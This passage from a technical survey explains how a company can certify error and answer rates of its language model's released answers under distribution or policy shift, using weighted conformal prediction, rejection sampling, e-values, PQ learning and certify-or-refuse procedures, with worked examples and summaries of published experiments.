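If answers are simply right or wrong, the company can use a simpler version and split its 5% significance level equally between the risk and the answer rate. With 5 errors in 120 released answers at a threshold fixed in advance, the p-value for the hypothesis that more than 10% of released answers are wrong is 0.016, which is still below 2.5%. With 120 answers released for 200 questions, the 97.5% binomial lower confidence bound on the answer rate is 52.8%. The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most 10% of its released answers are wrong and that it answers at least 52.8% of the questions.

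## Reweighting answers from a different policy (2019 to 2026)

The company's certificate covers the March version of its model. For the June version, the company can pay its experts to mark 200 new answers, or try to reuse the old marks through importance weighting, which gives more weight to the March answers that the June version would give more often than the March version did. The importance weight of an observation is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the calibration distribution. If the weights are exact, finite-sample guarantees still hold after the change of distribution. However, reweighting loses information, and the loss can be small or nearly total depending on how unequal the weights are.

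### Weighted conformal prediction

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) developed the method for covariate shift, in which the distribution of questions changes from $P(x)$ to $\tilde P(x)$ but the distribution of the correct answer to any given question stays the same. The weight of a question is $w(x)=\tilde P(x)/P(x)$.

The proof changes one line of the argument for split conformal prediction. Suppose someone has shuffled the company's 200 calibration questions together with the new one. Under exchangeability, each of the 201 is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the likelihood that question $i$ is the new one contains the factor $\tilde P(x_i)$ in place of $P(x_i)$, and everything else is common to all 201 cases. The probability that question $i$ is the new one is therefore

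$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{w(x_1)+\dots+w(x_{201})}.$$

The general condition behind this step is weighted exchangeability, which means that the joint density is a product of one weight per observation and a function whose value does not depend on the order of the observations. Independent draws from different distributions satisfy this condition whenever the density ratios exist, and so do some dependent data.

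The operator finds the cut-off by sorting the calibration values from small to large and adding up their $p_i$ until the total reaches $1-\alpha$. The new question's value is unknown, so its weight is placed at infinity, the worst case. When all weights are equal, this gives the 181st of 200 values, as before. When they are unequal, the cut-off depends on the new question's weight. If that weight is more than $\alpha$ of the total, the calibration weights add up to less than $1-\alpha$, and the prediction set has to contain every candidate answer.

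The weights need to be correct only up to a constant factor, because a common factor cancels in $p_i$. Without weights or ties, set coverage exceeds its target by at most $1/(n+1)$ on average, but with weights, one heavily weighted observation can push coverage much further above the target.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%. They shifted the test set artificially and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits. On the shifted data, ordinary conformal prediction had an average coverage of 82.2%, and the weighted version with exact weights had 90.8%. They also estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from test inputs, since the odds it gives are proportional to the weight. Average coverage with the estimated weights was 91.0%. One of the two classifiers they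 tried sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1 that an input came from the test set, which implies an infinite weight, so they clipped its output.

### From new questions to a new policy

In the company's case the questions stay the same and the policy changes. Dividing the June version of the distribution $P(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)\,r(z\mid x,a)$ by the March version leaves

$$w(x,a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{June}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{March}}(a\mid x)},$$

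because the distribution of questions and the marking rule cancel. A change of policy is thus a covariate shift in which the question and the answer together play the part of the input.

The argument requires overlap, which means that any answer the June version can give must have a positive probability under the March version. Otherwise the company has no labels for some of the answers it will release, and reweighting cannot make up for the missing labels. Sampling settings that exclude unlikely words can eliminate overlap, even between two copies of the same model.

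The target policy must also be chosen without using the calibration answers. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) states explicitly that, under covariate shift, the test distribution must not depend on the calibration draws. If the company picked the June version because it did well on the 200 marked questions, the weights above would not be enough.

If the score is based on agreement and the company compares each March answer with nine other March answers, the distribution of the score also changes with the policy, and the ratio for a single answer does not correct for that. The company can instead draw nine June answers to each old question and measure how well the marked March answer agrees with them. Given the question and the answer, the score then has the same distribution as it will have in use. This requires more computation but no new labels.

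### Off-policy conformal prediction

Research on this problem comes from the study of contextual bandits, in which a system sees a context, chooses an action and receives an outcome. A context might be a patient, with a dose as the action. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, construct an interval for the outcome before the new policy has chosen its action. They therefore cannot use the ratio for a particular action and have to average over actions:

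$$w(x,y)=\frac{\int P(y\mid x,a)\,\pi_{\text{target}}(a\mid x)\,da}{\int P(y\mid x,a)\,\pi_{\text{cal}}(a\mid x)\,da}.$$

This ratio depends on the outcome $y$, so the method tests each candidate outcome with its own weight and cut-off. The ratio also depends on $P(y\mid x,a)$, which is usually unknown. A selective predictor has an easier task because it already has the answer when it decides whether to release it, so it can use $w(x,a)$.

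With exact weights and overlap, the average set coverage under the target policy is at least $1-\alpha$ for any sample size. With weights $\hat w$ estimated on separate data, the guarantee drops to $1-\alpha-\Delta_w$, where

$$\Delta_w=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|\hat w-w|$$

and the average is over the calibration distribution. If the estimated weights are off by 0.1 on average, a 90% guarantee becomes an 85% guarantee. The operator cannot compute this loss, because it depends on the true weights.

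In their synthetic experiment, Taufiq and colleagues drew contexts and outcomes from normal distributions, with four possible actions and 5,000 calibration points. They kept the calibration policy fixed, moved the target policy away from it in two steps, and averaged over 10 runs. Neural networks estimated the calibration policy and the outcome distribution. The table gives set coverage, with a target of 90%, and mean interval length.

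| Method | No shift | Smaller shift | Larger shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted conformal | 90%, length 9.0 | 87%, length 9.0 | 85%, length 9.0 |
| Estimated weights | 90%, length 9.1 | 90%, length 9.5 | 91%, length 10.0 |
| Exact weights | 90%, length 8.9 | 90%, length 9.3 | 90%, length 9.6 |
| One interval for all contexts | 89%, length 24.1 | 91%, length 33.0 | 94%, length 43.1 |

The last method weights past outcomes by the ratio of the policies but ignores the context, which makes its intervals several times too long. Ignoring the shift lowered coverage by 5 percentage points here, but it can also raise coverage. On data about website recommendations, the unweighted method's set coverage rose from 91% to 96% as the policies became more different. An operator who skips the weights may therefore be too lax or too strict without knowing which.

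*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) avoids modelling the outcome. It keeps a subset of the old observations that looks as if the new policy had produced it. For each old observation, the method draws a comparison action from a third policy, proportional to the new policy divided by the old one, and keeps the observation if the two actions match. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the new one with 0.5 each. The third policy's probabilities are then 0.2 and 0.8, so a match is equally likely on either action, as the new policy requires. If the comparison action came from the new policy itself, the chances of a match would be 0.4 and 0.1, and the subset would still have the old proportions.

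The share of matches varies with the context, so weighted conformal prediction then corrects the mix of contexts. Set coverage is exact in finite samples if the old policy is known, but only asymptotic if it is estimated. The method suits a small number of actions, such as the company's choice of which of five models should answer a question, because two free-form texts would almost never match.

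### A high-probability version

These guarantees are all marginal. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) instead obtains a high-probability guarantee by rejection sampling. The method keeps each old observation with probability $w(x,a)/B$, where $B$ is the largest value that the ratio $w(x,a)$ can take, and discards the rest. Given how many remain, the kept observations are independent draws from the target distribution, so they need no weights. An ordinary binomial argument then limits the probability that the interval misses the outcome to $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$.

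Rejection sampling would also let the company return to the exact binomial certificate for selective risk. It keeps about one observation in $B$, because the average weight under the old policy is 1. With $B=2$, about 100 of the 200 March answers remain. At an answer rate of 60%, the system releases 60 of them, and the test for a 10% target at 95% confidence allows one error, compared with six for 120 fresh answers. With $B=5$, only about 24 released answers remain, fewer than the 29 needed to pass with no errors. The company also may not keep repeating the random draw until the test passes.

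If the old policy has to be estimated, the bound on the miss probability rises from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ plus the average error of the weights. If the estimated weights are rescaled to average 1, the bound rises by only half of that error, the same increase that Taufiq and colleagues found.

Wan and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 simulated observations, half for training and half for calibration, with a target of 80% and 1,000 repetitions. Taufiq and colleagues' method generally fell short because its model of the outcome had the wrong form. Rejection sampling reached the target in most cases, and lowering $\delta$ to 1% lengthened the intervals only moderately. However, the setting was favourable because the target policy was a narrower version of the calibration policy, so the ratio had a finite maximum. With these normal distributions, swapping the two policies would have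 made the ratio unbounded and rejection sampling unusable.

### Effective sample size

Weighted methods avoid discarding data, but they don't avoid the loss of information. Tibshirani and colleagues measure it with a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(w_1+\dots+w_n)^2}{w_1^2+\dots+w_n^2}.$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$ when all weights are equal and is close to 1 when a single weight dominates. In the wing-section experiment, the coverage of the prediction sets varied more from split to split with weights than without. An unweighted run on only $n_{\text{eff}}$ observations showed almost exactly the same spread as the weighted run.

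Suppose that 4 of the company's 200 answers have a weight of 25.5, and the other 196 have a weight of 0.5. The weights average 1, as they should, but the 4 heavy answers carry 51% of the total. The effective sample size is

$$\frac{200^2}{4\times25.5^2+196\times0.5^2}=\frac{40{,}000}{2{,}650}\approx 15.$$

At an error rate of 10%, the standard error rises from 2.1 percentage points to about 7.7. If experts mistakenly marked one of the heavily weighted answers as wrong, it would raise the estimated error rate by almost 13 points.

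The weight of the new answer also matters. If the June version gives another answer with a weight of 25.5, that answer makes up 25.5/225.5, or 11.3%, of the total weight. This exceeds the permitted 10%, so the prediction set contains every candidate. The company estimates that about half of the June answers are of this kind.

The formula can also overstate the effective sample size. Suppose half of the June answers belong to a type that the March version gave only 0.5% of the time, so each has a weight of 100. A sample of 200 March answers contains none of them about 37% of the time. All the observed weights are then close to 0.5, and the formula returns an effective sample size of 200, although the sample has no information about half of the June answers. The average weight reveals the problem because it is 0.5 when it should be near 1, but an operator who knows the weights only up to a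 constant cannot make this check. Weighted conformal prediction still remains valid, because a new answer with a weight of 100 would take about half the total weight and produce an uninformative set.

### The product over tokens

Language models have one advantage over most applications of importance weighting, which is that the weights may be known exactly. A model writes its answer as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns each a probability given what came before. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, and so

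$$w(x,a)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{June}}(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{March}}(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})}.$$

To compute this, the company needs the June model's probabilities for texts that the March model wrote. Weighted conformal prediction also needs the March model's probabilities for each new June answer, because each new answer has its own weight. The March model therefore has to stay available after its retirement. Rejection sampling avoids this but requires the maximum $B$. Both methods need probabilities from the actual sampling procedure, including the temperature. If the model writes out hidden reasoning before it answers, the product has to cover the reasoning too. If the operator cannot get these probabilities, it has to estimate the weights, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues requires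 a ratio that is known exactly or closely approximated.

The disadvantage is that products grow quickly. If the ratio is 1.05 for every token, the product is 1.6 after 10 tokens and about 131 after 100. Suppose the company knows only that no token's ratio exceeds 1.05. With rejection sampling, it would keep about 123 of its 200 marked answers if they were 10 tokens long, and one or two if they were 100 tokens long. If the answers were around 30 tokens long and the answer rate were 60%, it would have too few left for any certificate.

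Typical weights are less extreme than this bound, because token ratios above and below 1 partly cancel. If the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the effective sample size is roughly $n\,e^{-T\sigma^2}$, where $T$ is the answer's length in tokens. With $\sigma=0.05$, this is about 78% of $n$ at 100 tokens and 8% at 1,000. With $\sigma=0.2$, it is less than 2% at 100 tokens. A modest update to a model can therefore make its old long answers nearly useless for calibration.

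Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if only one early variable changes its distribution, and everything after it depends on earlier variables as before, the product reduces to the ratio for that variable. Similarly, if the company keeps both models and changes only how often it sends questions to each, the weight is the ratio of the new routing probability to the old one, however long the answers are.

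The other way is to ignore differences in wording. If the mark and the score depend only on the fact stated, such as a founding year, the company can compute weights from the probability that each model states that year, however it is worded. This averages the very uneven weights of different phrasings and can only make them more even. But nobody can sum over all phrasings, so the company would have to estimate these probabilities from repeated samples, and the weights would no longer be exact. If 8 of 10 March answers and 5 of 10 June answers give 1998, the estimated weight is 5/8, or 0.625, with a large error.

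### Old labels or new ones

Reweighting labels that the company has already paid for requires only computation, but collecting more answers from the old policy is rarely sensible. In the earlier calculation for a true risk of 5%, a certificate takes about 300 fresh questions. Rejection sampling with $B=5$ would take about 1,500 March answers. If the effective sample size is 15 out of 200, the certificate would take roughly 4,000, because 15 fresh labels would carry about as much information as all 200 old ones.

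For short answers, the company has a cheaper option than either. It draws one June answer to each of its 200 questions and looks for the same answer among the ten already marked for that question. If it finds a match, the old mark still applies, because the marking rule depends only on the question and the answer. The experts mark only the rest. If 140 of the 200 June answers have a match, the company needs only 60 new labels to get a calibration sample of 200 independent observations from the June policy. The exact binomial test then applies unchanged, without weights.

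Reweighting therefore makes most sense when new labels are impossible or very expensive to get and the policy has changed little. For example, a clinic cannot observe the medical outcome a past patient would have had on a different dose. An operator of a language model can nearly always sample new answers to old questions, so only the experts' time is scarce.

### Selective guarantees from e-values

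Most of the methods above control set coverage, while the company wants to control errors among released answers. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, address this with a method called SCoRE. It builds on e-values, non-negative numbers whose expected value is at most 1 when a hypothesis is true, so that a large one is evidence against the hypothesis. In SCoRE, the loss $L$ of a new answer, between 0 and 1, takes the place of the hypothesis. A risk-adjusted e-value is a number $E\ge 0$, computed without knowing $L$, that satisfies

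$$\mathbb{E}[L\,E]\le 1.$$

A large $E$ is then evidence that the loss is small. If the system releases an answer only when $E\ge 1/\alpha$, the loss it incurs is never more than $\alpha L E$, so the expected loss is at most $\alpha$. Bai and Jin call this expected loss the marginal deployment risk. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it is the joint risk.

The e-value comes from exchangeability. If a threshold depends on the 201 questions only as a collection, the new question contributes, on average, at most 1/201 of the total loss of the answers that pass it. So 201 divided by that total, or 0 if the new answer does not pass, satisfies the inequality. Because the new loss is unknown, the method uses the least favourable value. With right-or-wrong marks, this reproduces the joint-risk rule of conformal risk control. The e-values add an extension to selective risk and to shifted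 data.

For the selective version, the system decides on a batch of $m$ questions at once. The selective deployment risk is the expected share of wrong answers among those it releases, counted as zero if it releases none. This risk equals the joint risk for a batch of one and approaches the selective risk as the batch grows. To control the selective deployment risk, the system releases the largest number $\tau$ of answers such that each has an e-value of at least $m/(\alpha\tau)$.

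Suppose the company decides on 100 questions at a time, with $\alpha=10\%$. To release 60 answers, each needs an e-value of at least 16.7. If $k$ of the company's 200 calibration answers are wrong but pass the threshold, the e-value is $201/(k+1)$, so $k$ can be at most 11. With 120 calibration answers passing, the binomial test allowed only 6. Bai and Jin's limit is higher because their guarantee is marginal, and therefore weaker.

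Under covariate shift, each calibration loss in the e-value is multiplied by its weight, and the weights' total replaces the 201. The same formula covers a change of policy if the weight is the ratio $w(x,a)$. For joint risk with right-or-wrong marks, the system releases a new answer if

$$\frac{w_{\text{new}}+\text{total weight of wrong answers that score at least as well}}{w_{\text{new}}+\text{total weight of all calibration answers}}\le\alpha.$$

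In the example with 4 heavy answers and a joint-risk target of 5%, the system can release a new answer with a weight of 0.5 if as many as 19 wrong light answers score above it, but not if even one wrong heavy answer does. It never releases a new answer with a weight of 25.5, whatever its score. The method controls both risks in finite samples when the weights are known. When they are estimated, it controls the risks only asymptotically, and the estimates must converge to the true weights. A variant that also adjusts the weights to balance a model of the loss needs only the weights or the model to converge, not both.

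Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on a vision-and-language model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The loss compared each report with an expert's on 14 findings. Over 100 random splits, each with 100 calibration images and 200 test images, the average risk stayed close to or below its targets. In simulations with 1,000 calibration points and batches of 100, thresholds based on uniform concentration bounds also kept the risk low but released far fewer cases than SCoRE. SCoRE's basic selective version was still rather cautious. Dividing all the e-values in a batch by one random number between 0 and 1 preserves the guarantee and releases more cases, but makes the decision depend partly on chance.

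The X-ray experiment did not involve a shift. In the main test of the weights on real data, Bai and Jin shifted the test data by molecular weight and then selected drug candidates from a set of 906. The risk stayed under control even with estimated weights, but the shift was mild. Their weight function only takes values between 0.5 and 1, so no candidate counted more than twice as much as another, and the effective sample size could not fall below about 89% of the actual one. The weights of whole sentences written by two versions of a language model vary far more.

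## Shifts of unknown size and the option to refuse a certificate (2020 to 2026)

Reweighting needs importance weights, which an operator often cannot get. When a change in the law brings the company its first questions about pensions, nobody knows how probable any given question was before the change or is now. However, the company does receive the new questions, unlabelled, at no cost. Since 2020, researchers have studied how far unlabelled questions can replace known weights, and what an operator should do when they are not enough.

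### Abstaining under an arbitrary shift

The 2010 rule of El-Yaniv and Wiener answers only where all classifiers that fit the training examples agree. Its guarantee of no errors holds under any shift of the questions, because the proof does not use their distribution. But for some simple classes of classifier, a learner that may never err needs exponentially many examples before it answers most questions, even without a shift.

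Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow a few errors in exchange for more answers. Their learner receives $n$ labelled examples from a distribution $P$ and $n$ unlabelled ones from a new distribution $Q$. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it, and succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$(\text{abstention rate under } P)+(\text{joint risk under } Q)\le\epsilon .$$

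They call this PQ learning. The two distributions can differ in any way, but each input must have the same correct label under both, and some classifier in a known class must get every label right. The class must also have a finite VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs to which its members can assign every possible combination of labels.

The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples. It then searches the class of classifiers for another one that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. The labels are not enough to determine which of the two is right, so the system abstains wherever they differ. It repeats this on the new examples it still answers until it finds no such classifier. The true classifier is in the class and agrees with $h$ on the training examples, so it cannot differ from $h$ on many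 of the remaining new examples.

Without the new examples, no abstention rule could achieve this. An adversary who finds a single input that the system answers wrongly can repeat it, and any rule fixed in advance will keep answering it. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this attack on a classifier of handwritten letters. They also mixed capitals into the test data of a classifier trained on lower-case letters. A variant of Rejectron that ignores the labels kept accuracy high and abstained mostly on the repeated errors or the capitals.

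This protection requires more examples. The achievable $\epsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ instead of the usual $d/n$, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can do better in general. With $d=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, the error is about 10% instead of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The system may also abstain more often under $Q$ than under $P$, by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. If half of the company's new questions are about pensions and none of its earlier ones were, that distance is at least 0.5, and the system may abstain on every pension question. The company can observe the answer rate without labels. If $\epsilon$ is 5% and the system answers 40% of the new questions, the selective risk is at most 5%/40%, or 12.5%.

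For a language model, the label would be whether an answer is right, and no known class of modest VC dimension contains a perfect judge of that. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider the case where the best classifier has a small error rate $\eta$ under both distributions. No learner can then guarantee a total of errors and abstentions below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is about 10% when $\eta$ is 1%. The result shows that abstention can protect against an arbitrary shift, but it doesn't give the company a usable threshold.

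*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to policies that act step by step. The learner has a record of what an expert does in a training environment, but for the new environment it has only the situations that the same expert passes through. Dashcam footage, for example, shows where a driver went but not how the driver turned the wheel. The algorithm keeps a base policy and a small set of alternatives that fit the demonstrations equally well, and it stops as soon as any alternative would act differently from the base policy.

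The argument that a small set of rivals is enough uses exchangeability. Suppose someone draws $K$ rivals and one challenger independently from the same distribution over policies. By symmetry, the probability that the challenger disagrees with the base policy before every rival does is at most $1/(K+1)$, or 5% for 19 rivals. A minimax argument then gives a random way of choosing rivals that works against every challenger, including the unknown expert.

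If the total cost of a run is bounded, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the number of steps. Applying Rejectron separately at each of $H$ steps would multiply that number by $H^2$. Policies that act at random, as language models do, are harder to imitate safely, requiring at least on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ labelled demonstrations, compared with about $1/\epsilon^2$ for deterministic policies. The learned policy rarely stops in the training environment. In the new environment, its cost before it stops is little more than the expert's would have been. There is no guarantee of how long it will run there before stopping, just as PQ learning does not guarantee an answer rate.

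### A bound for weights fixed in advance

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, which Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani posted in 2022 and published in 2023, needs no class that contains the truth. The operator gives each calibration question $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 without looking at the data, for example a lower weight for older questions. The new question has a weight of 1, so the normalised weights are

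$$\tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{w_1+\dots+w_n+1}.$$

The cut-off is then a weighted quantile, with the new question's weight placed at infinity, as in weighted conformal prediction. But these weights are guesses at how relevant each old question is and need not equal any ratio of probabilities. The bound requires no assumption about what has changed, so it covers a new model version or marking rule as well as new questions.

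To derive it, let $s=(s_1,\dots,s_{n+1})$ be the list of misfit values for the correct answers, with the new question's value last. Let $s^{(i)}$ be the same list with the $i$-th and last values swapped. Call a position strange if its value lies above the weighted $1-\alpha$ quantile of the list. In any list, the strange positions have total weight at most $\alpha$.

1. Draw a position $K$ at random, choosing $i$ with probability $\tilde w_i$, independently of the data. This is where the proof needs weights fixed in advance. Swap the $K$-th and last values, so that position $K$ now holds the new value.
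2. If the prediction set misses the correct answer, position $K$ is strange in the swapped list. The swap cannot raise the cut-off, because the new question's weight moves from infinity to a finite value and no calibration question has a larger weight.
3. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the sum of $\tilde w_i\Pr(\text{position } i \text{ is strange in } s^{(i)})$ over all positions.
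4. Replacing $s^{(i)}$ by $s$ changes each probability by at most the total variation distance between the two lists. After the replacement, the sum is the expected weight of the strange positions in $s$, which is at most $\alpha$.

This gives

$$\Pr(\text{the set contains the correct answer})\ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(s,s^{(i)}).$$

With exchangeable data, all the distances are zero. If the values are independent, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance $d_i$ between the $i$-th value and the new one.

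Suppose 150 of the company's 200 calibration questions are a year old, with $d_i=0.10$, and 50 are from last month, with $d_i=0.02$. The bound gives these figures for a target of 90%.

| Weight of each old question | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed set coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 points | 74.1% |
| 0.1 | 7.6 points | 82.4% |
| 0 | 3.9 points | 86.1% |

Discarding the old questions gives the best guarantee here but leaves only 50. Even if those 50 came from exactly the right distribution, the standard deviation of set coverage across calibration samples would be 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for 200 questions.

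In practice, the company cannot fill in this table, because the distances depend on the misfit values of correct answers to new questions, and computing those requires labels. A company with enough labels for that could calibrate on them directly. The distances also do not reflect the direction of the shift. If the new questions are easier, set coverage may go up, but the bound still goes down. An operator can still conclude that a small shift causes at most a small loss, and that giving doubtful questions low weights limits the loss.

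A similar calculation applies to selective risk at a fixed threshold. If the total variation distance between the old and new joint distributions of score and correctness is $d$, the joint risk can rise by at most $d$, and the selective risk by at most $d$ divided by the old answer rate. At an answer rate of 60%, a distance of 0.05 could add up to 8.3 percentage points to the company's selective risk, almost doubling a risk of 10%.

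### Weights from similar questions

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates weights from labelled questions in an old subject and unlabelled questions in a new one. A separate model turns each question into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings. The weights then come from a classifier trained to tell the two subjects apart, as in the wing-section experiment of Tibshirani and colleagues.

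With so many dimensions, the estimated weight of a new question can be so large that the prediction set has to contain every answer. Lin and colleagues therefore replace that weight with a constant $\lambda$, normally 1. Sets can still grow when the shift is large, because a classifier that separates the subjects easily gives calibration weights close to zero. If $\lambda = 1$ and these weights add up to less than 9, the set must again contain every answer to meet a 90% target.

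They tested the method on 16 open language models with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, here with six options each. Calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another gave 272 pairs. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the 90% coverage target on some pairs for every model, and for several models it fell short on more than half of the pairs. Reweighting raised the median set coverage for every model and helped most where the shortfall had been largest, but it made the sets modestly larger.

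The theory supports these results less than it seems to. Lin and colleagues extend the bound of Barber and colleagues to estimated weights, but their extension requires $\lambda$ to be at least as large as every calibration weight. True importance weights average 1, so under a real shift the largest will usually exceed 1, and the default $\lambda$ is then too small to meet this condition.

The theorem as printed also has a gap, because the position $K$ in the proof now depends on the data but the bound still uses only the distances between misfit values. Suppose nothing has shifted, but a faulty classifier gives a weight of 2 to the easier half of the questions and 0 to the harder half, and $\lambda$ is 2. All distances are zero, so the theorem would guarantee set coverage of at least 90%. But if every hard question has a larger misfit value than every easy one, the cut-off lies among the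 easy questions and the sets miss the correct answer to every hard one. The real set coverage is then about 45%. A correct version would have to compare the values and the weights together. The improvement on MMLU is therefore a measured result, and the company has no proof that it would see the same improvement on its own questions.

### Recalibrating after continued pretraining

A model that keeps learning changes its policy, and its operator may not know which subjects users will ask about. In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one subject after another. TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, had five subjects. They held out 2,000 questions per subject from training, half to learn how to recognise the subject and half for calibration.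 One subject then dominated the test questions, but its identity was not an input to the method.

It estimates the mix using its own classification error rates. For example, suppose it assigns 90% of history questions, 20% of geography questions and 55% of the new questions to history. If $h$ is the true share of history questions among the new ones, then $0.9h+0.2(1-h)=0.55$, so $h$ is 50%. The method then reweights or resamples the calibration questions to match the estimated mix. On TriviaQA, the estimated number of questions per subject was off by 1% to 11% on average. On HotpotQA, where the subjects overlap more, the error reached 24%.

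The system can also refuse a question when repeated samples disagree too much. It sets its refusal threshold by trading failures on unanswerable questions against wrong refusals of answerable ones. Suppose the permitted error is 10% and the model can answer 80% of the questions. If the system fails on only 5% of the unanswerable questions, it can use the remaining allowance to wrongly refuse about 1.4% of the answerable ones.

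Without reweighting, set coverage was too high when the easier geography questions dominated the test and too low when the harder entertainment questions did. With reweighting or resampling, it stayed close to the target. The sets could still be too large to be useful. For Llama 3.1 8B on the entertainment-heavy test, they averaged 10.5 answers at a 95% target and 1.7 at a 75% target.

Zhou and Cheng claim exact finite-sample coverage for the reweighted version, but their proof assumes the estimated mix is correct. They also omit the new question's own weight from the weighted quantile, and they choose the refusal thresholds by searching for the smallest sets on the same calibration data. The close match between set coverage and target is therefore an experimental finding. It also doesn't show that old answers stay usable after training, because Zhou and Cheng sample new answers to the stored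 questions after each round, so only the mix of subjects differs between calibration and use. They resample because, as they point out, answers from different versions of the model are not exchangeable. Comparing the new answers with stored correct ones takes no expert time in their setting, but the company would have to pay for new marks.

### A certificate with a minimum answer rate

Yu and Liu's joint certificate for selective risk and answer rate covers only independent data from a single distribution. In the preprint *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study what such a certificate requires when the questions shift. The operator sets a maximum selective risk $\alpha$ and a minimum answer rate $\beta$ for the new questions. The procedure uses $n$ labelled old questions and $m$ unlabelled new ones to either certify a threshold as meeting both limits or refuse. A valid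 procedure issues a false certificate with probability at most $\delta$, whatever the distributions.

The cost depends on how close the demand is to what is possible. Let $\beta^*$ be the highest answer rate at which any rule could keep the selective risk at or below $\alpha$, and let $s=\beta^*-\beta$ be the slack. Let $\kappa$ be the amount by which the chance of error exceeds $\alpha$ on the last questions that such a rule would admit. Up to constant factors, a valid procedure can be sure of an even chance of certifying only if

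$$n\gtrsim\frac{\beta}{(\kappa s)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\gtrsim\frac{\beta}{s^2}.$$

Bounding the risk requires the labelled questions, and bounding the answer rate requires the unlabelled ones. For $\alpha=20\%$, $\beta=60\%$, a slack of 10 percentage points and $\kappa=0.05$, the formulas give about 24,000 labelled questions and 60 unlabelled ones. Halving the slack quadruples both numbers. The proof compares pairs of situations that differ just enough to make the demand impossible to meet in one of them, a difference that cannot be detected if the sample is too small. The proof covers values of $\alpha$ from 20% to 90%, so it does not cover the company's target of 10%.

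Liu and colleagues give a procedure that matches these rates up to constant and logarithmic factors when the importance weights are known and bounded. They also prove that no procedure can match the rates when the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights. For $\alpha=\beta=50\%$ and a limit of 2 or more, every valid procedure, however much data it has, will probably refuse in some situation where the demand can be met with 25 percentage points to spare.

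A simple case shows how more data can fail to help. Suppose there are a billion equally likely old questions, the model gets half of them right, and nothing visible separates that half from the other. The new users may ask only questions that the model gets right, or only questions that it gets wrong. Either way, the weights are 2 for half of the questions and 0 for the rest. With a few hundred labelled old questions and a few hundred new ones, hardly any question appears in both samples, so the data look the same in both cases. A procedure that certified the system in the first case would also certify it in the second, where every answer is wrong. A larger sample could eventually reveal the difference, but for any sample size, a large enough collection of questions would hide it. PQ learning rules this case out by assuming that a classifier from a simple class can separate the two halves.

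To get a usable procedure, Liu and colleagues make a stronger assumption. The operator divides the questions into groups before seeing the data, and the weights must be equal within each group. The company might use holidays, tax and pensions. The procedure works in four steps:

1. It estimates each group's weight from one part of the old questions and one part of the new ones.
2. For each candidate threshold, it uses the remaining labelled questions to compute an upper bound on the weighted average of the loss minus $\alpha$, counting abstentions as zero. The bound must lie below zero by a margin that allows for errors in the weights.
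3. It uses the remaining new questions to compute a lower bound on the answer rate, which needs neither weights nor labels.
4. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, it returns the one with the highest bound on the answer rate. If none passes, it refuses.

If the weights vary within a group, the guarantee can fail, and it is impossible to tell by how much from the questions alone. In a simulation that Liu and colleagues designed to break the assumption of constant weights within each group, the procedure issued false certificates.

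They also compared procedures in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs in each and $\delta=5\%$. The last column gives the number of settings in which the rate of false certificates significantly exceeded $\delta$.

| Procedure | Settings with any certificates | Settings with too many false ones |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Weights estimated by group | 8 | 0 |
| No minimum answer rate | 112 | 108 |
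| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates used without a margin | 1,024 | 662 |

The first two procedures issued no false certificates. The last three are not guaranteed to meet both demands at once, so their failures do not contradict their own theorems. The table also shows that certification takes more observations when the weights are unknown. In one setting, the procedure with known weights began to certify at about 4,000 observations and the one with estimated weights at about 524,000, though some of this gap comes from other differences between the two procedures. Certification also became rarer with more groups. With about a million observations, the procedure certified in every run with 4 groups, in 72% of runs with 8, and in none with 16.

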